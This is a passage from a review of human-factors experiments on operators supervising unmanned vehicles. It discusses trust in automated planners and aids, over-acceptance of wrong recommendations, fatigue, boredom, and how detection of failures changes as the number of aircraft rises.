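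The same experiment tried to influence participants through a graph of their progress. A red line on the graph supposedly showed how earlier users had done. For half of the participants, the line was based on the weaker earlier performers and ended at 53.2% of the area, while for the others it was based on the stronger ones and ended at 76.6%. Clare expected the high line to lower trust in the planner and make people intervene more, but it had no measurable effect on either, and performance did not differ. Participants who saw the high line reported 30% less confidence in their own performance, and many said the gap between the line and their progress frustrated them.

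When asked how their trust in the automated scheduler (AS) had changed during the missions, 42% of participants said it had fallen and 17% said it had risen. One wrote, "If there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust [the AS]". Such an operator might accept more schedules when busy without becoming more confident in them. A trust questionnaire would not detect this, even though a bad schedule is most likely to go unchecked in this situation.

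### An agent that was wrong in three missions out of eight

Mercado and colleagues designed the experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) so that they could tell which recommendations an operator should reject. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles of different types. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, and the agent gave a different amount of explanation in each block.

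The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block. The errors came from outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. They resemble the errors of a planner whose objective leaves something out, because a plan can look sound until the operator compares it with information from elsewhere.

Since the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong, they could calculate an over-acceptance rate from the three wrong ones and a refusal rate from the five right ones. A participant who always took the agent's first choice would be right in five of the eight missions (62.5%) and have an over-acceptance rate of 100%.

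A total score can't replace the over-acceptance and refusal rates, because participants with the same score can make different errors. Suppose rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a correct decision, and two participants each get six missions out of eight right. One might need to check more, having accepted all five right recommendations and two of the three wrong ones, for an over-acceptance rate of 67%. The other might need a better sense of when to trust the agent, having rejected all three wrong recommendations but also two of the right ones, for an over-acceptance rate of zero and a refusal rate of 40%.

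Mercado and colleagues found that performance and trust both rose as the agent explained more, with no increase in workload or response time. Even with the least explanation, however, the agent was wrong in 37.5% of missions, so people had more frequent reminders to check its proposals than they would with a dependable planner. Each block also contained only three errors, too few to give a meaningful over-acceptance rate for any one participant.

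### Acceptance rates and the quality of the plans

Most of these experiments measured operators' performance by the outcome of the whole mission. The table compares their measures of agreement with the automation and their criteria for a good decision.

| Experiment | Measure of agreement or trust | Test of a good decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings, Clare and Hart | Whether operators considered schedules when prompted | Performance over the mission |
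| Cummings, How and colleagues | Share of schedules that consenters changed | Performance over the mission |
| Clare, Maere and Cummings | Time between prompts and between replans | Performance over the mission |
| Clare | Trust ratings and the operator's actions | Performance over the mission |
| Mercado and colleagues | Response to each recommendation | Whether that recommendation was right |

The MIT figure closest to an acceptance rate comes from the nine consenters, who changed about 30% of the proposals and so presumably accepted most of the other 70%. This is very weak evidence about over-acceptance. If 20 out of 100 schedules were bad, the consenters could have changed all 20 along with ten good ones, or changed 30 good ones and accepted every bad one. Their over-acceptance rate could therefore be anything from zero to 100%. If 40 schedules were bad, they must have accepted at least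 ten, and the rate would be between 25% and 100%. The formula for deriving over-acceptance from dependence and accuracy can't narrow the range, because it requires the planner's reliability and the accuracy of each decision, which mission scores don't include.

An operator who changes a schedule doesn't necessarily correct it. The operator may notice a fault and replace it with a worse one, or may improve a schedule that was already good enough. A count of changes includes both as disagreements with the planner.

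Researchers could measure the quality of the schedules in a simulation like OPS-USERS. The targets moved along fixed paths, the experimenters knew their positions, and the software recorded every action by the operator. In principle, researchers could rerun a session from each decision, once with the proposed schedule and once with the operator's version, and compare the results over the next few minutes. They would need to hold later decisions constant so that a lucky search task didn't make a bad schedule look good. If the nine consenters answered every prompt, they considered about 340 proposals in all, which is enough to estimate an over-acceptance rate for the group, though not for each person.

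## Two hours with advice that is right 60% or 87% of the time

Unlike the MIT team, Wohleber and colleagues fixed in advance how often the automation would be wrong. In their study, 131 psychology students at the University of Central Florida each supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours, using ALOA, the simulation from the Air Force experiments on levels of automation. An aid made recommendations in two surveillance tasks. Its recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 students and 60% of the time for the other 64. The team chose these values to fall on either side of the 70% crossover.

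The team also studied how fatigue affects the use of automation. On the harder of the two tasks, participants accepted less of the aid's advice as the session went on. The team had predicted that tired operators would accept more of it to save effort.

### An easy job with two kinds of picture

Participants did not have to fly the aircraft or plan routes, and the experimenters kept the workload low, at about two events a minute, so that monotony would tire people. In *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, Matthews distinguishes this fatigue, which comes from the task itself, from the effects of lost sleep and the body clock.

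| Task | Events in two hours | Time limit | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation and rerouting | 20 each | – | Everything, without error |
| Image analysis | 60 | 30 s | Recommended an answer |
| Weapon release | 60 | 20 s | Recommended an answer |
| Clicking on unidentified aircraft | 48 | 10 s | Nothing |
| Comparing pairs of digits | 16 | 10 s | Nothing |
| Answering radio calls | 16 | 15 s | Nothing |
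| Clicking on warning lights | 16 | 15 s | Nothing |
| Chat questions | 8, plus 16 messages to ignore | – | Nothing |

The image analysis task was the diamond-counting task from Miller's experiment. Each image contained 19 to 26 symbols, and the aid highlighted one of eight possible counts. In the weapon release task, participants looked at a photograph of two to seven tanks, in which the aid had put red boxes around the ones it classed as enemies. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in body shape and barrel length. Participants had to decide whether the aid had marked the right tanks. The aid also recommended whether to authorise the strike, and participants then either confirmed that recommendation or chose the other option.

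Both tasks used management by consent, so participants had to answer every item themselves. Each task had 60 items, of which the 87% reliable aid got 8 wrong and the 60% reliable aid got 24 wrong.

Participants trained for about an hour with the aid they would later use, and pilot tests had confirmed that people noticed the difference in reliability. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the group with the more reliable aid rated its workload at 32 on average, and the other group at 40. Task engagement, a questionnaire measure of energy, motivation and alertness, fell sharply in both groups over the two hours, evidently because the work was monotonous, but distress did not rise.

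### Accuracy in each quarter of an hour

Wohleber and colleagues divided the session into eight 15-minute blocks. The table shows the change in accuracy since the first block as an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Minutes | Images, 86.7% aid | Images, 60% aid | Weapon release, 86.7% aid | Weapon release, 60% aid |
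|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.49* | −0.95* | −0.79* | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | +0.37* | −0.28 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.81* | −1.05* | −0.09 | −0.62* |
| 60–75 | −0.07 | −0.40* | −0.47* | −0.53* |
| 75–90 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −1.02* | −1.04* |
| 90–105 | +0.18 | −0.39* | −0.37 | −1.99* |
| 105–120 | +0.28* | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

Accuracy declined most clearly on weapon release. With the 60% aid, it was below its starting level from 45 to 105 minutes and then recovered completely. With the 87% aid, it was below that level only from 60 to 90 minutes. A vigilance decrement usually sets in during the first 20 to 30 minutes, so this one came late. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that the task used up attention slowly, and that participants made an extra effort at the end because they could see the aircraft nearing the end of their routes.

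Participants also left more pictures unopened on both tasks after about 45 minutes. This neglect varied irregularly over time and didn't differ between the two aids.

Some of these ups and downs may reflect differences in image difficulty rather than changes in the participants. Image accuracy fell in both groups between 15 and 30 minutes, recovered, and fell again between 45 and 60 minutes. Fatigue doesn't normally follow that pattern, but a few difficult images in those two blocks would produce it. Each block had only seven to nine items of each type, and the better aid made an average of one error per block on each task. In a block of eight items, the aid's reliability would be 75% with two errors and 100% with none.

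Wohleber and colleagues acknowledge that this variation may have added noise. If everyone with the same aid saw the items in the same order, the problem could be more serious than noise, because testing more people would not average it out. Their paper does not describe rotating the order, which would have separated the effect of time from the effect of particular items.

### Dependence on the aid

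Participants with the more reliable aid accepted far more of its recommendations on both tasks. Reliability explained more of the variation in dependence than differences between people did. Accepting more advice from a more reliable aid is sensible, so it isn't a sign of complacency.

Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016) reported in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* that these 131 participants depended less on both aids over time, though the decline was smaller with the reliable one. The fuller 2019 analysis found that dependence generally declined on the weapon release task but showed no clear trend on the image task. Participants tended to accept too many recommendations at first and too few by the end, relative to the aid's reliability.

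When dependence equals reliability, the number of wrong recommendations the operator accepts equals the number of right ones the operator rejects or lets lapse. Early in the session, participants accepted too many recommendations, so the wrong ones they accepted outnumbered the right ones they rejected or let lapse. By the end they accepted too few, and the reverse was true.

### Over-acceptance early and late

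Weapon release has two options, so the earlier formula gives the over-acceptance rate w from dependence (D), accuracy (A) and reliability (r):

w = ½ · (1 + (D − A)/(1 − r))

Accuracy was about the same in the last block as in the first (the small rises in the table are not significant), but dependence was lower, so D − A fell. The over-acceptance rate also fell. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations at the end of the two hours than at the start, whereas growing complacency would have led them to accept more.

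With accuracy unchanged, every 10-point drop in dependence on the 60% aid means that over-acceptance fell by 12.5 points and acceptance of right recommendations by about 8. For the 86.7% aid, the same drop would mean that over-acceptance fell by about 38 points and acceptance of right recommendations by about 6.

Wohleber and colleagues plot dependence and accuracy as curves, so any exact over-acceptance rate for the 87% aid is doubtful. Misreading the gap between the curves by 2 points would shift the rate by 2.5 points for the 60% aid but by 7.5 points for the 87% aid. Uneven reliability adds more error. If the 87% aid gave two wrong recommendations in a block of eight instead of one, 1 − r, the share of wrong recommendations in the formula, would double.

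The middle of the session is harder to judge. Between 90 and 105 minutes, participants with the 60% aid were far less accurate than at the start. If their accuracy fell by more than their dependence, they were accepting more wrong recommendations than at the start, even though they were accepting fewer overall. Accuracy and dependence did not move closely together, so over-acceptance may have risen temporarily.

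Timed-out items also complicate the estimate. *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) gives the scoring rules for a companion experiment with the same simulation. Under management by consent, a timed-out item stayed in the total for both measures but counted neither as a correct answer nor as agreement with the aid. If the two-hour study used the same rules, the formula overestimates over-acceptance by half the share of wrong recommendations that timed out. If 10% of them timed out, for example, the estimate would be 5 percentage points too high.

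### Did tired participants stop judging the aid?

Wohleber and colleagues suggest that dependence on the aid may have declined because tired participants dropped the additional task of judging how well it was doing. Participants may therefore have increasingly ignored the aid and answered for themselves, even though this made their work harder.

The explanation would fit the image task better than the weapon release task. In the image task, participants could ignore the highlighted number and count the diamonds themselves. In the weapon release task, they had to decide whether the aid's red boxes, which appeared in the image, marked the right tanks, so they could hardly answer without judging the aid's work. Yet dependence on the aid declined in the weapon release task and showed no clear trend in the image task.

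The questionnaires also don't support the idea that fatigue made people ignore the aid. If it had, the participants who felt least engaged should have depended on it least, but in the second hour neither engagement nor distress predicted dependence on the aid in either task. The study was large enough to find that less engaged participants left more images unopened, so it had some chance of finding a similar link with dependence.

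Unopened pictures might explain part of the decline. If unanswered items counted as failures to agree, dependence would fall as neglect rose, even if participants treated the pictures they opened exactly as before. Neglect did rise after 45 minutes, but it was similar for the two aids, so it can't easily explain why dependence fell more steeply with the less reliable one.

Participants' experience of the aid's mistakes could explain that difference without fatigue. Those with the 60% aid met 24 wrong recommendations per task, compared with 8 for those with the 87% aid, and each one they noticed was a reason to trust the aid less. But participants had already trained with the same aid for an hour, and should have learned something about its reliability then.

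Guessing could also explain the results from the middle of the session. A person who stops looking closely at the tanks and clicks on either option at random will accept about half of the recommendations, so both dependence and accuracy would drift towards 50%. Guessing can't explain the last block, when accuracy had recovered but participants still accepted fewer recommendations than at the start.

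Some participants may have been better than others at noticing that an aid was unreliable. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016) found that people with more video-game expertise depended less on a low-reliability aid. This doesn't fit well with the MIT team's suspicion that frequent gamers trust automation too much. However, gamers may well be wary of an aid that is often wrong and still trust a reliable one too much.

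### The same tasks under a heavier workload

The companion experiment tested the effect of workload directly. Lin had 101 students supervise four aircraft for an hour, with an aid that was right 80% of the time on the same two surveillance tasks. Half the students had few other tasks and half had many. Within each half, some used management by consent and some used management by exception.

The experimenters raised the workload by increasing the warning lights, radio calls, digit comparisons, information requests and irrelevant chat messages from 102 an hour to 820. The number of image and weapon-release items stayed the same. The figures below come from Lin, except for the image-task dependence, which follows from Lin's averages.

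| Measure | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0–100) | 46 | 57 |
| Accuracy, average of both tasks | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Dependence, image analysis | 75.7% | 75.5% |
| Dependence, weapon release | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Items never opened, average per task | 3.9 | 8.4 |

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2020) write in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* that they had expected busy participants to depend more on the aid, since it was quite reliable and would have saved them effort. Instead, busy participants tended to depend on it less. Lin had predicted this in the dissertation on the same experiment, so although the result contradicts one theory of how people use attention, it is less surprising than the article suggests. The effect was also modest. Across both tasks, the fall in dependence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051), and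 it came almost entirely from weapon release.

Participants averaged 75.7% accuracy on weapon release, below the 80% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation. Their dependence averaged 72.9% on this task, and the formula gives an over-acceptance rate of about 43% from these two averages. They accepted about 80% of the right recommendations. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they lost more right answers by rejecting good advice or letting it lapse than they gained by catching errors.

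Lin does not give weapon-release accuracy separately for each workload, but the averages limit the possible values. Suppose that accuracy fell at least as much on weapon release as on the image task, as Lin's description suggests, and that image accuracy did not rise with demand. Participants then accepted wrong recommendations about as often under high demand (42% to 46%) as under low demand (40% to 44%), but accepted right ones less often (about 77%, compared with about 84%).

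Even that loss may not reflect distrust, because some of the apparent disuse of the aid was probably due to a shortage of time. Participants under high demand never opened an average of 12 weapon-release items, about twice as many as under low demand. For those working by consent, every item that timed out lowered both dependence and accuracy.

Lin and colleagues found evidence that some people rejected the aid deliberately. Conscientious participants were especially likely to override it under high demand, apparently because they preferred to take charge. This may not have been a mistake, since Lin and colleagues also report that conscientiousness was associated with better performance when demand was high.

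### When a missed item goes ahead anyway

The level of automation also affected dependence, which averaged 75.6% under management by exception and 72.8% under management by consent. The difference may reflect slightly more complacency when the machine acts by default, but the scoring rules could also produce it without any change in behaviour. Under consent, ignoring an item until it timed out counted against agreement with the aid, but Lin had no category for timed-out items under exception.

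If the exception group's score left out ignored items, the consent group would only have to leave about 4% of its items unanswered to produce a difference of this size. It left an average of 5.1 items per task unopened, which would be more than 4% unless each task had more than about 130 items in the hour. If the exception group's score counted ignored items as accepted, the bias would be even larger.

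Neglect is a better indicator of the risk. Participants left 7.1 items per task unopened under exception and 5.1 under consent. Under exception the system also acts on unopened items, so with an aid that is right 80% of the time, about 1.4 wrong actions per task would go unchecked.

The two experiments are evidence against a simple rule that a heavy workload makes people accept more of a machine's recommendations. Lin's participants depended less on the machine in the harder task when they had more to do. Dependence in the harder task also fell during Wohleber's two-hour session, which participants rated as easier than even Lin's quieter condition. Neither result contradicts the 1993 finding that people with other tasks miss silent failures, because participants in that experiment could forget about the gauges they were monitoring, whereas a picture in a queue calls for an answer. A heavy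 workload seems to have little effect on whether an operator accepts a bad recommendation after opening an item, but it has a larger effect on whether the operator opens the item at all.

That choice can come close to complacency. Lin's instructions ranked the surveillance tasks above the lights, calls and chat, yet participants left more surveillance items unopened when those minor tasks became more frequent. Perhaps they trusted the aid to handle those items, or perhaps they responded to whatever had just flashed or made a sound. If they were relying on the aid, they should have neglected more items under management by exception than under management by consent. They did, by two items per task, but high demand increased neglect by more than four.

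## Four hours with little to do

The students in the two-hour ALOA session had to handle about two events a minute. Participants in an MIT experiment had far less to do over four hours, and they were distracted for nearly half of that time. Hart (2010) describes the experiment in a master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, and Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) summarise it in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*.

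### A mission at a tenth of the speed

Participants used OPS-USERS, the simulation in which a planner proposes schedules for four vehicles. Hart slowed the vehicles to a tenth of their earlier speed, so one took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets, and the software made one available at the start of each hour so that nobody could find them all early. Participants did not know this. The planner prompted them for a decision on a new schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

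Three people at a time sat in a mock control room, each with a separate mission. They had a second screen with internet access, and they could read, eat, use their phones or talk to each other. Each participant earned $125, and the best performer also received a $250 gift card. Hart tested 39 people but lost the data from nine to software failures, leaving 11 women and 19 men.

Compulsory tasks took up 1.87% of the mission on average, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. Participants also replanned without a prompt, added search tasks and edited targets, which brought their total busy time to 11.4%, or about 27 minutes. Busy time did not differ significantly between the three prompt intervals (p = .935). The results are therefore more informative about differences between people than about the effect of workload.

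### What the video showed

Hart's team filmed the participants and sorted their time into three states. In directed attention, the participant appeared focused on the interface and did nothing else. In divided attention, the participant kept looking at the interface while doing something else, such as eating, stretching or chatting. In the distracted state, the participant paid no attention to the interface and might be reading, sleeping or talking with their back to the screen. Three raters agreed completely on the five videos used to check the coding.

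On average, participants spent 34% of the time in directed attention, 22% in divided attention and 44% (about an hour and three quarters) distracted. Phones, homework, email, books and similar distractions took up 29% of the mission. Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

The raters' agreement shows that the coding rules were clear, but video can't show whether someone facing the screen is thinking about the mission. Participants who turned away weren't completely cut off, because chat messages came with a sound and windows opened automatically when a vehicle found a target or was ready to fire. Someone reading a book could respond late to such an event without missing it.

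### Attention and performance

Hart's performance score combined how many targets participants found and destroyed with how quickly they did so. Participants with more directed attention tended to score better, but the correlation was moderate and only marginally significant (0.372, p = .056). Participants who did worst at destroying hostile targets spent 56% of their time distracted, compared with 41% for those who did best.

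The table shows the eight best performers. Lower scores are better, on a scale from 0 to 8.

| Rank | Score | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 41% | 23% | 36% |

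The winner had the highest share of directed attention of all 30 participants. The least distracted participant, who was distracted 7% of the time, did not make the top eight, but two people who were distracted about 70% of the time did. The top eight averaged 42% directed attention, compared with about 31% for the other 22. They were distracted 41% of the time on average, only slightly less than the others, at about 45%.

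The runner-up spent much of the mission in a political debate that lasted about two hours. He turned back to his mission about 84 times during the debate, or once every 86 seconds on average. If these checks were evenly spaced, no event went unattended for longer than that. The vehicles needed almost an hour to cross the map, so such a delay would have had little effect on his performance. The woman he was debating also looked away whenever he did, but she turned to a project on her laptop and did not perform as well.

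Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently. This is plausible for a slow mission, but the evidence is largely the behaviour of one man, whom the researchers singled out after seeing his score. Hart gives no comparable count of looks for the weaker performers, who may have switched just as often.

MIT News went further and reported that operators "performed better, with a little distraction". The experiment can't support that claim because every participant had distractions available, so there was no comparison group without them. Overall, participants who were more distracted also tended to perform worse.

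Hart's conclusion about workload is also too strong. The Yerkes–Dodson curve, an inverted U, predicts that performance falls when people have either too much or too little to do. Hart writes in the results that the experiment neither confirmed nor refuted the low end of the curve, but states in the conclusion that the curve does not hold there. The conclusion relies partly on a comparison with the earlier ten-minute missions, in which nobody destroyed every hostile target. Over a third of the participants in the four-hour mission did, and five destroyed none. But the four-hour mission had only two hostile targets, while the ten-minute missions had five.

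The kind of operator who did well also seems to have changed with the pace. In the ten-minute missions, the best group played more video games than average and included nobody with military experience. In the four-hour mission, frequent gamers were worse at destroying hostile targets, and six of the top eight operators had military experience. Hart suggested that gamers need constant stimulation but did not test this. The samples were too small for either result to be a good basis for selecting operators.

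### Chimes to bring attention back

The runner-up's habit of looking back inspired a follow-up experiment. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine MIT students complete two four-hour missions on different days. In one mission, the students wore wireless headphones that played chimes to prompt them to check the screen, at a rate that rose and fell.

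The paper states that the runner-up was distracted 45% of the time and directed 37%. Hart's text and table both give 37% distracted and 45% directed, so the figures are probably swapped in the later paper.

The chimes did not improve performance. The students needed little reminding, since their attention was directed 64% of the time and distracted only 12%. Some found the chimes confusing because they were already using the interface when the chimes sounded.

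Mkrtchyan and colleagues still suggest that alerts could help distracted operators, because the least attentive student looked at the screen more when chimes were more frequent. He was the only one of the nine with a significant correlation. If chimes had no effect on anyone, nine independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 37% chance of producing at least one such result. His score was also lower with the chimes than without them, though he had the chimes in his first session and may have improved with practice.

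### The Army's symbol-watching task

*Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) describes the US Army's four-hour study. The 22 participants were soldiers, but not specifically drone operators. They sat in a simulator for training drone crews and watched a map, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. They had no automated aid to check.

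Each soldier worked for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19, with a 15-minute break between. The order was counterbalanced, so half the soldiers would have started at the slower pace. Even that pace was twice that of the two-hour ALOA study, so "low workload" meant something very different here than at MIT.

Kelley and colleagues summarise the result by saying that performance began to decline after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45 minutes under both workloads. That describes response time averaged over the two workloads. This average rose from 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes to 1.21 seconds in the second and 1.28 seconds in the third.

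In the first session, accuracy under low workload fell from about 92% to 88% and then to roughly 80%, but under high workload it stayed at about 91%. The analysis that included both workloads found no significant effect, so these figures don't establish that having too little to do is worse. In the second session, accuracy also declined under high workload.

It is unclear from the response times which workload was worse. The text describes responses as slower under low workload, but the printed averages are 1.05 seconds for low workload and 1.45 for high. The report also gives the same test statistic for the effects of both workload and time, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

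In the second session, some soldiers also had to keep a camera pointed at a target by hand, while others had five minutes of bright blue-green light before the mission and again during the break. Neither measure produced a reliable benefit, but the three groups, including one with no countermeasure, had only five, five and ten members. Kelley and colleagues call the result inconclusive, so the study doesn't show that a second task or brighter light fails to help.

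### Boredom, fatigue or a reasonable choice

A late response after a quiet period does not show why the operator was late. The operator may have been bored and found it hard to keep paying attention, or may have been tired and slow despite trying hard. The operator may also have learned that little happens and that a short delay does no harm, and reasonably decided to look elsewhere, much as the ideal monitor in Moray and Inagaki's argument would.

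These explanations predict different behaviour. An interesting event or a larger reward should quickly restore a bored operator's performance but do less for a tired one. An operator who chooses to look elsewhere should check more often when events become more frequent or delays have worse consequences. But the causes can occur together. Hart cites a fatigue study of Predator drone crews in which 92% of pilots reported moderate to total boredom.

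| Study | Scripted automation failures | Evidence on boredom | Evidence on fatigue | Evidence on choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | None described | Comments after the mission | Rating of the previous two nights' sleep | Video and a log of actions |
| Mkrtchyan and colleagues | None described | Questionnaire on proneness to boredom | Hours slept on the previous two nights | Video, log and interviews |
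| Kelley and colleagues | None; no automated aid | Questionnaire on proneness to boredom | Brain activity (EEG); at least six hours' sleep required | None |

The boredom questionnaires measured how easily people get bored in general, which can't show whether someone was bored when they responded late. In the follow-up at MIT, the best and worst performers had the same boredom score. The sleep questions measured how rested people were before the mission rather than how tired they became during it.

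The Army's brain recordings could have helped to detect drowsiness, but Kelley and colleagues used them to compare workloads, not to follow changes over the two hours. They also asked soldiers to rate their workload every two minutes, but had to discard the ratings because most people kept giving the same answer. The timing of the decline is more informative, because performance stopped getting worse after 45 minutes, and fatigue that builds up over hours would normally keep making it worse. A better test of fatigue would compare soldiers who did the low-workload task before the break with those who did it afterwards.

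Researchers could separate some of the explanations by matching the MIT video to the log and checking whether the participant was facing the screen when each event that drew a late response appeared. If so, the delay would point to a lapse of attention, perhaps from fatigue or boredom. A participant who was facing away could have been bored or could have chosen not to watch, and researchers would need boredom ratings from during the mission to tell which. Hart's three prompt intervals also offered a test of choice, since people prompted every 10 minutes had more reason to watch than those prompted every 30, but Hart pooled the three groups when analyzing attention.

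The clearest evidence that operators chose to pay less attention comes from interviews in the follow-up. Several students said that they knew the system better in their second session and could watch it less while still feeling that they were achieving the mission's goals. Directed attention fell to 58% in that session, and performance scores did not differ significantly. This is consistent with students sensibly adjusting how much they watched, but attention could also have fallen because a second four-hour session was more boring, and nine people are too few to rule out a loss in performance.

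Researchers also disagree about whether the laboratory itself causes vigilance to decline. Wohleber and colleagues cite Hancock's view that it declines because typical laboratory displays bore people and take away their sense of control, which real workplaces may not do. Warm instead blames the monitoring role itself, which would make the same decline likely in a real control room. The MIT participants' directed attention fell even though they had more freedom than most participants in laboratory monitoring studies. But they were also free to do something more interesting, so the result doesn't show which view is right.

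None of these experiments measured a failure-detection rate. As in the shorter OPS-USERS missions, the researchers did not count how many bad schedules participants accepted. The nearest thing to an automation failure in Hart's mission was a lost target, which the vehicles could not find again at its last known or predicted position. Each participant lost an average of 0.93 targets. More directed attention was associated with slightly better tracking, about 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points of attention, perhaps because attentive operators intervened with a search task. But more operator activity was associated with worse tracking, which Hart attributes to interference with the automation. A lost target could therefore result from too little watching or too much intervention, and Hart does not report whether participants noticed the losses.

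## What changes when the number of aircraft rises

Most of the experiments described so far kept the number of aircraft fixed, usually at four. With more aircraft to check, an operator who is just as diligent returns to each one less often and misses more failures. Researchers have to allow for this before they attribute missed failures to complacency.

### How long a round of checks takes

Suppose that nothing announces a failure, so the operator has to find it by looking. There are n aircraft, each check takes d seconds, and the operator spends a share f of the time on checks. Because of the other work in between, a check comes round every d/f seconds, and a full round of the aircraft takes

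T = n · d / f

A failure can begin at any point in the round, so the wait until the operator next checks that aircraft is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. If the operator must see the failure within W seconds, the chance of catching it is

P = W / T = (W · f) / (n · d)

up to a maximum of 1. The table uses illustrative values: 5 seconds per check, 40% of the time spent checking, and 30 seconds in which to see the failure. The last two columns assume that each aircraft has one failure.

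| Aircraft | Full round | Chance of catching a failure | Average number caught | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 s | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 s | 60% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 100 s | 30% | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 150 s | 20% | 2.4 | 9.6 |

Once a round takes longer than 30 seconds, adding aircraft no longer increases the number of failures caught. This operator catches an average of 2.4 failures with either four or twelve aircraft, so tripling the number of aircraft multiplies the misses by six. More effort would help only partly, because an operator who did nothing but check twelve aircraft would still need 60 seconds for a round and would catch half of the failures.

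Real operators could do worse than this, because the calculation assumes that every check reveals the failure and that the operator visits the aircraft in strict rotation. An operator who made the same number of checks but picked each aircraft at random would catch about 49% of failures with four aircraft and 19% with twelve. Extra aircraft also bring extra messages and route changes, which leave less time for checks. Suppose that 60% of the operator's time is available for the aircraft, and that messages and route changes take up 5% for each one. Four aircraft then leave 40% for checks, as in the table, but eight leave only 20%, and the chance of catching a failure with eight falls from 30% to 15%.

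A good display could help by showing the state of several aircraft in one glance. Alarms change the result more. If an alarm announces a share h of the failures, and the operator answers every alarm in time, the overall chance of catching a failure is

h + (1 − h) · P

When an alarm announces 90% of failures, the operator catches 96% of all failures with four aircraft and 92% with twelve. The overall rate falls only slightly, but the share of unannounced failures that the operator catches falls from 60% to 20%. An experiment that reports only the overall rate would not show this larger drop.

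False alarms also increase with the number of aircraft. If each aircraft produces one every ten minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds to rule it out, false alarms take up 13% of the operator's time with four aircraft and 40% with twelve, which is all the time the operator in the table had for checks.

### Traffic conflicts with one, three and five aircraft

At NASA's Ames Research Center, Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested how well pilots respond to alarms as the number of aircraft rises. A detect-and-avoid system warns a remote pilot about nearby traffic and shows which headings and altitudes are safe. The existing standards for such systems assumed one aircraft per pilot. Fifteen active-duty drone pilots, with an average of 1,701 hours of uncrewed flight, each flew three 40-minute scenarios, with operator-to-aircraft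 ratios of 1:1, 1:3 and 1:5. (The abstract gives sixteen pilots, but the method and the statistics fit fifteen.)

The pilots sent aircraft to marked areas, where each had to circle for four or five minutes. They timed this with a stopwatch they started themselves, then moved the aircraft on. Twice in each scenario, they received a message ordering a camera search. The experimenters also scripted six conflicts per scenario, in which another aircraft would come too close unless the pilot manoeuvred. Each conflict alert came with a sound and was either yellow, which meant the pilot had time to consult air traffic control first, or red, which meant the pilot had to act immediately. The traffic display showed the area around only one aircraft at a time, so a pilot sometimes had to switch to the aircraft in conflict before responding.

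| Measure | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a yellow alert | 15.7 s | 19.9 s | 19.2 s |
| Response to a red alert | 8.6 s | 10.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Conflicts in which the aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Extra time spent circling | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

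Pilots kept the required distance in 262 of the 265 conflicts. Only one of the three losses of separation came from a late response, by a pilot with five aircraft. In the other two, the pilot returned to course too soon. Three events are too few to show a trend, and the true rate with five aircraft could plausibly be as high as about 8%.

The number of aircraft did not significantly affect response times when there was only one conflict. Pilots performed worse when two of their aircraft came into conflict at once. They usually dealt first with the aircraft already on the display, and the other waited about 30 seconds on average for a manoeuvre. Some pilots did not notice the second conflict until its alert turned red and sounded again. That second sound would not have helped if the alert had failed, and Monk and colleagues describe no alert failures in the experiment.

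Performance fell far more on tasks without an alert. Pilots got no signal when a conflict was over, so they had to remember to send the aircraft back to its route. They also got no signal when the circling time was up, and with five aircraft they overran it by more than three and a half minutes. In the checking calculation, the average wait for an unprompted check is half a round, so going from three aircraft to five should lengthen it by two thirds, but the actual overrun nearly tripled. That would make sense if pilots also had less time for checks with five aircraft, though some may have left an aircraft circling on purpose because it did no harm.

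Monk and colleagues conclude that efficiency falls drastically as the number of aircraft rises. The overruns support this, but the number of missions completed per aircraft changed less: it was 2.9 with one aircraft, 3.1 with three and 2.5 with five. The pilots said they could comfortably manage about three aircraft at most without more automation.

The number of aircraft made little difference to how pilots handled working alarms, as in the Illinois flights with one and two aircraft. This result does not show how many failures pilots would have caught if those failures did not trigger an alarm.

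### Cadets with three and five aircraft

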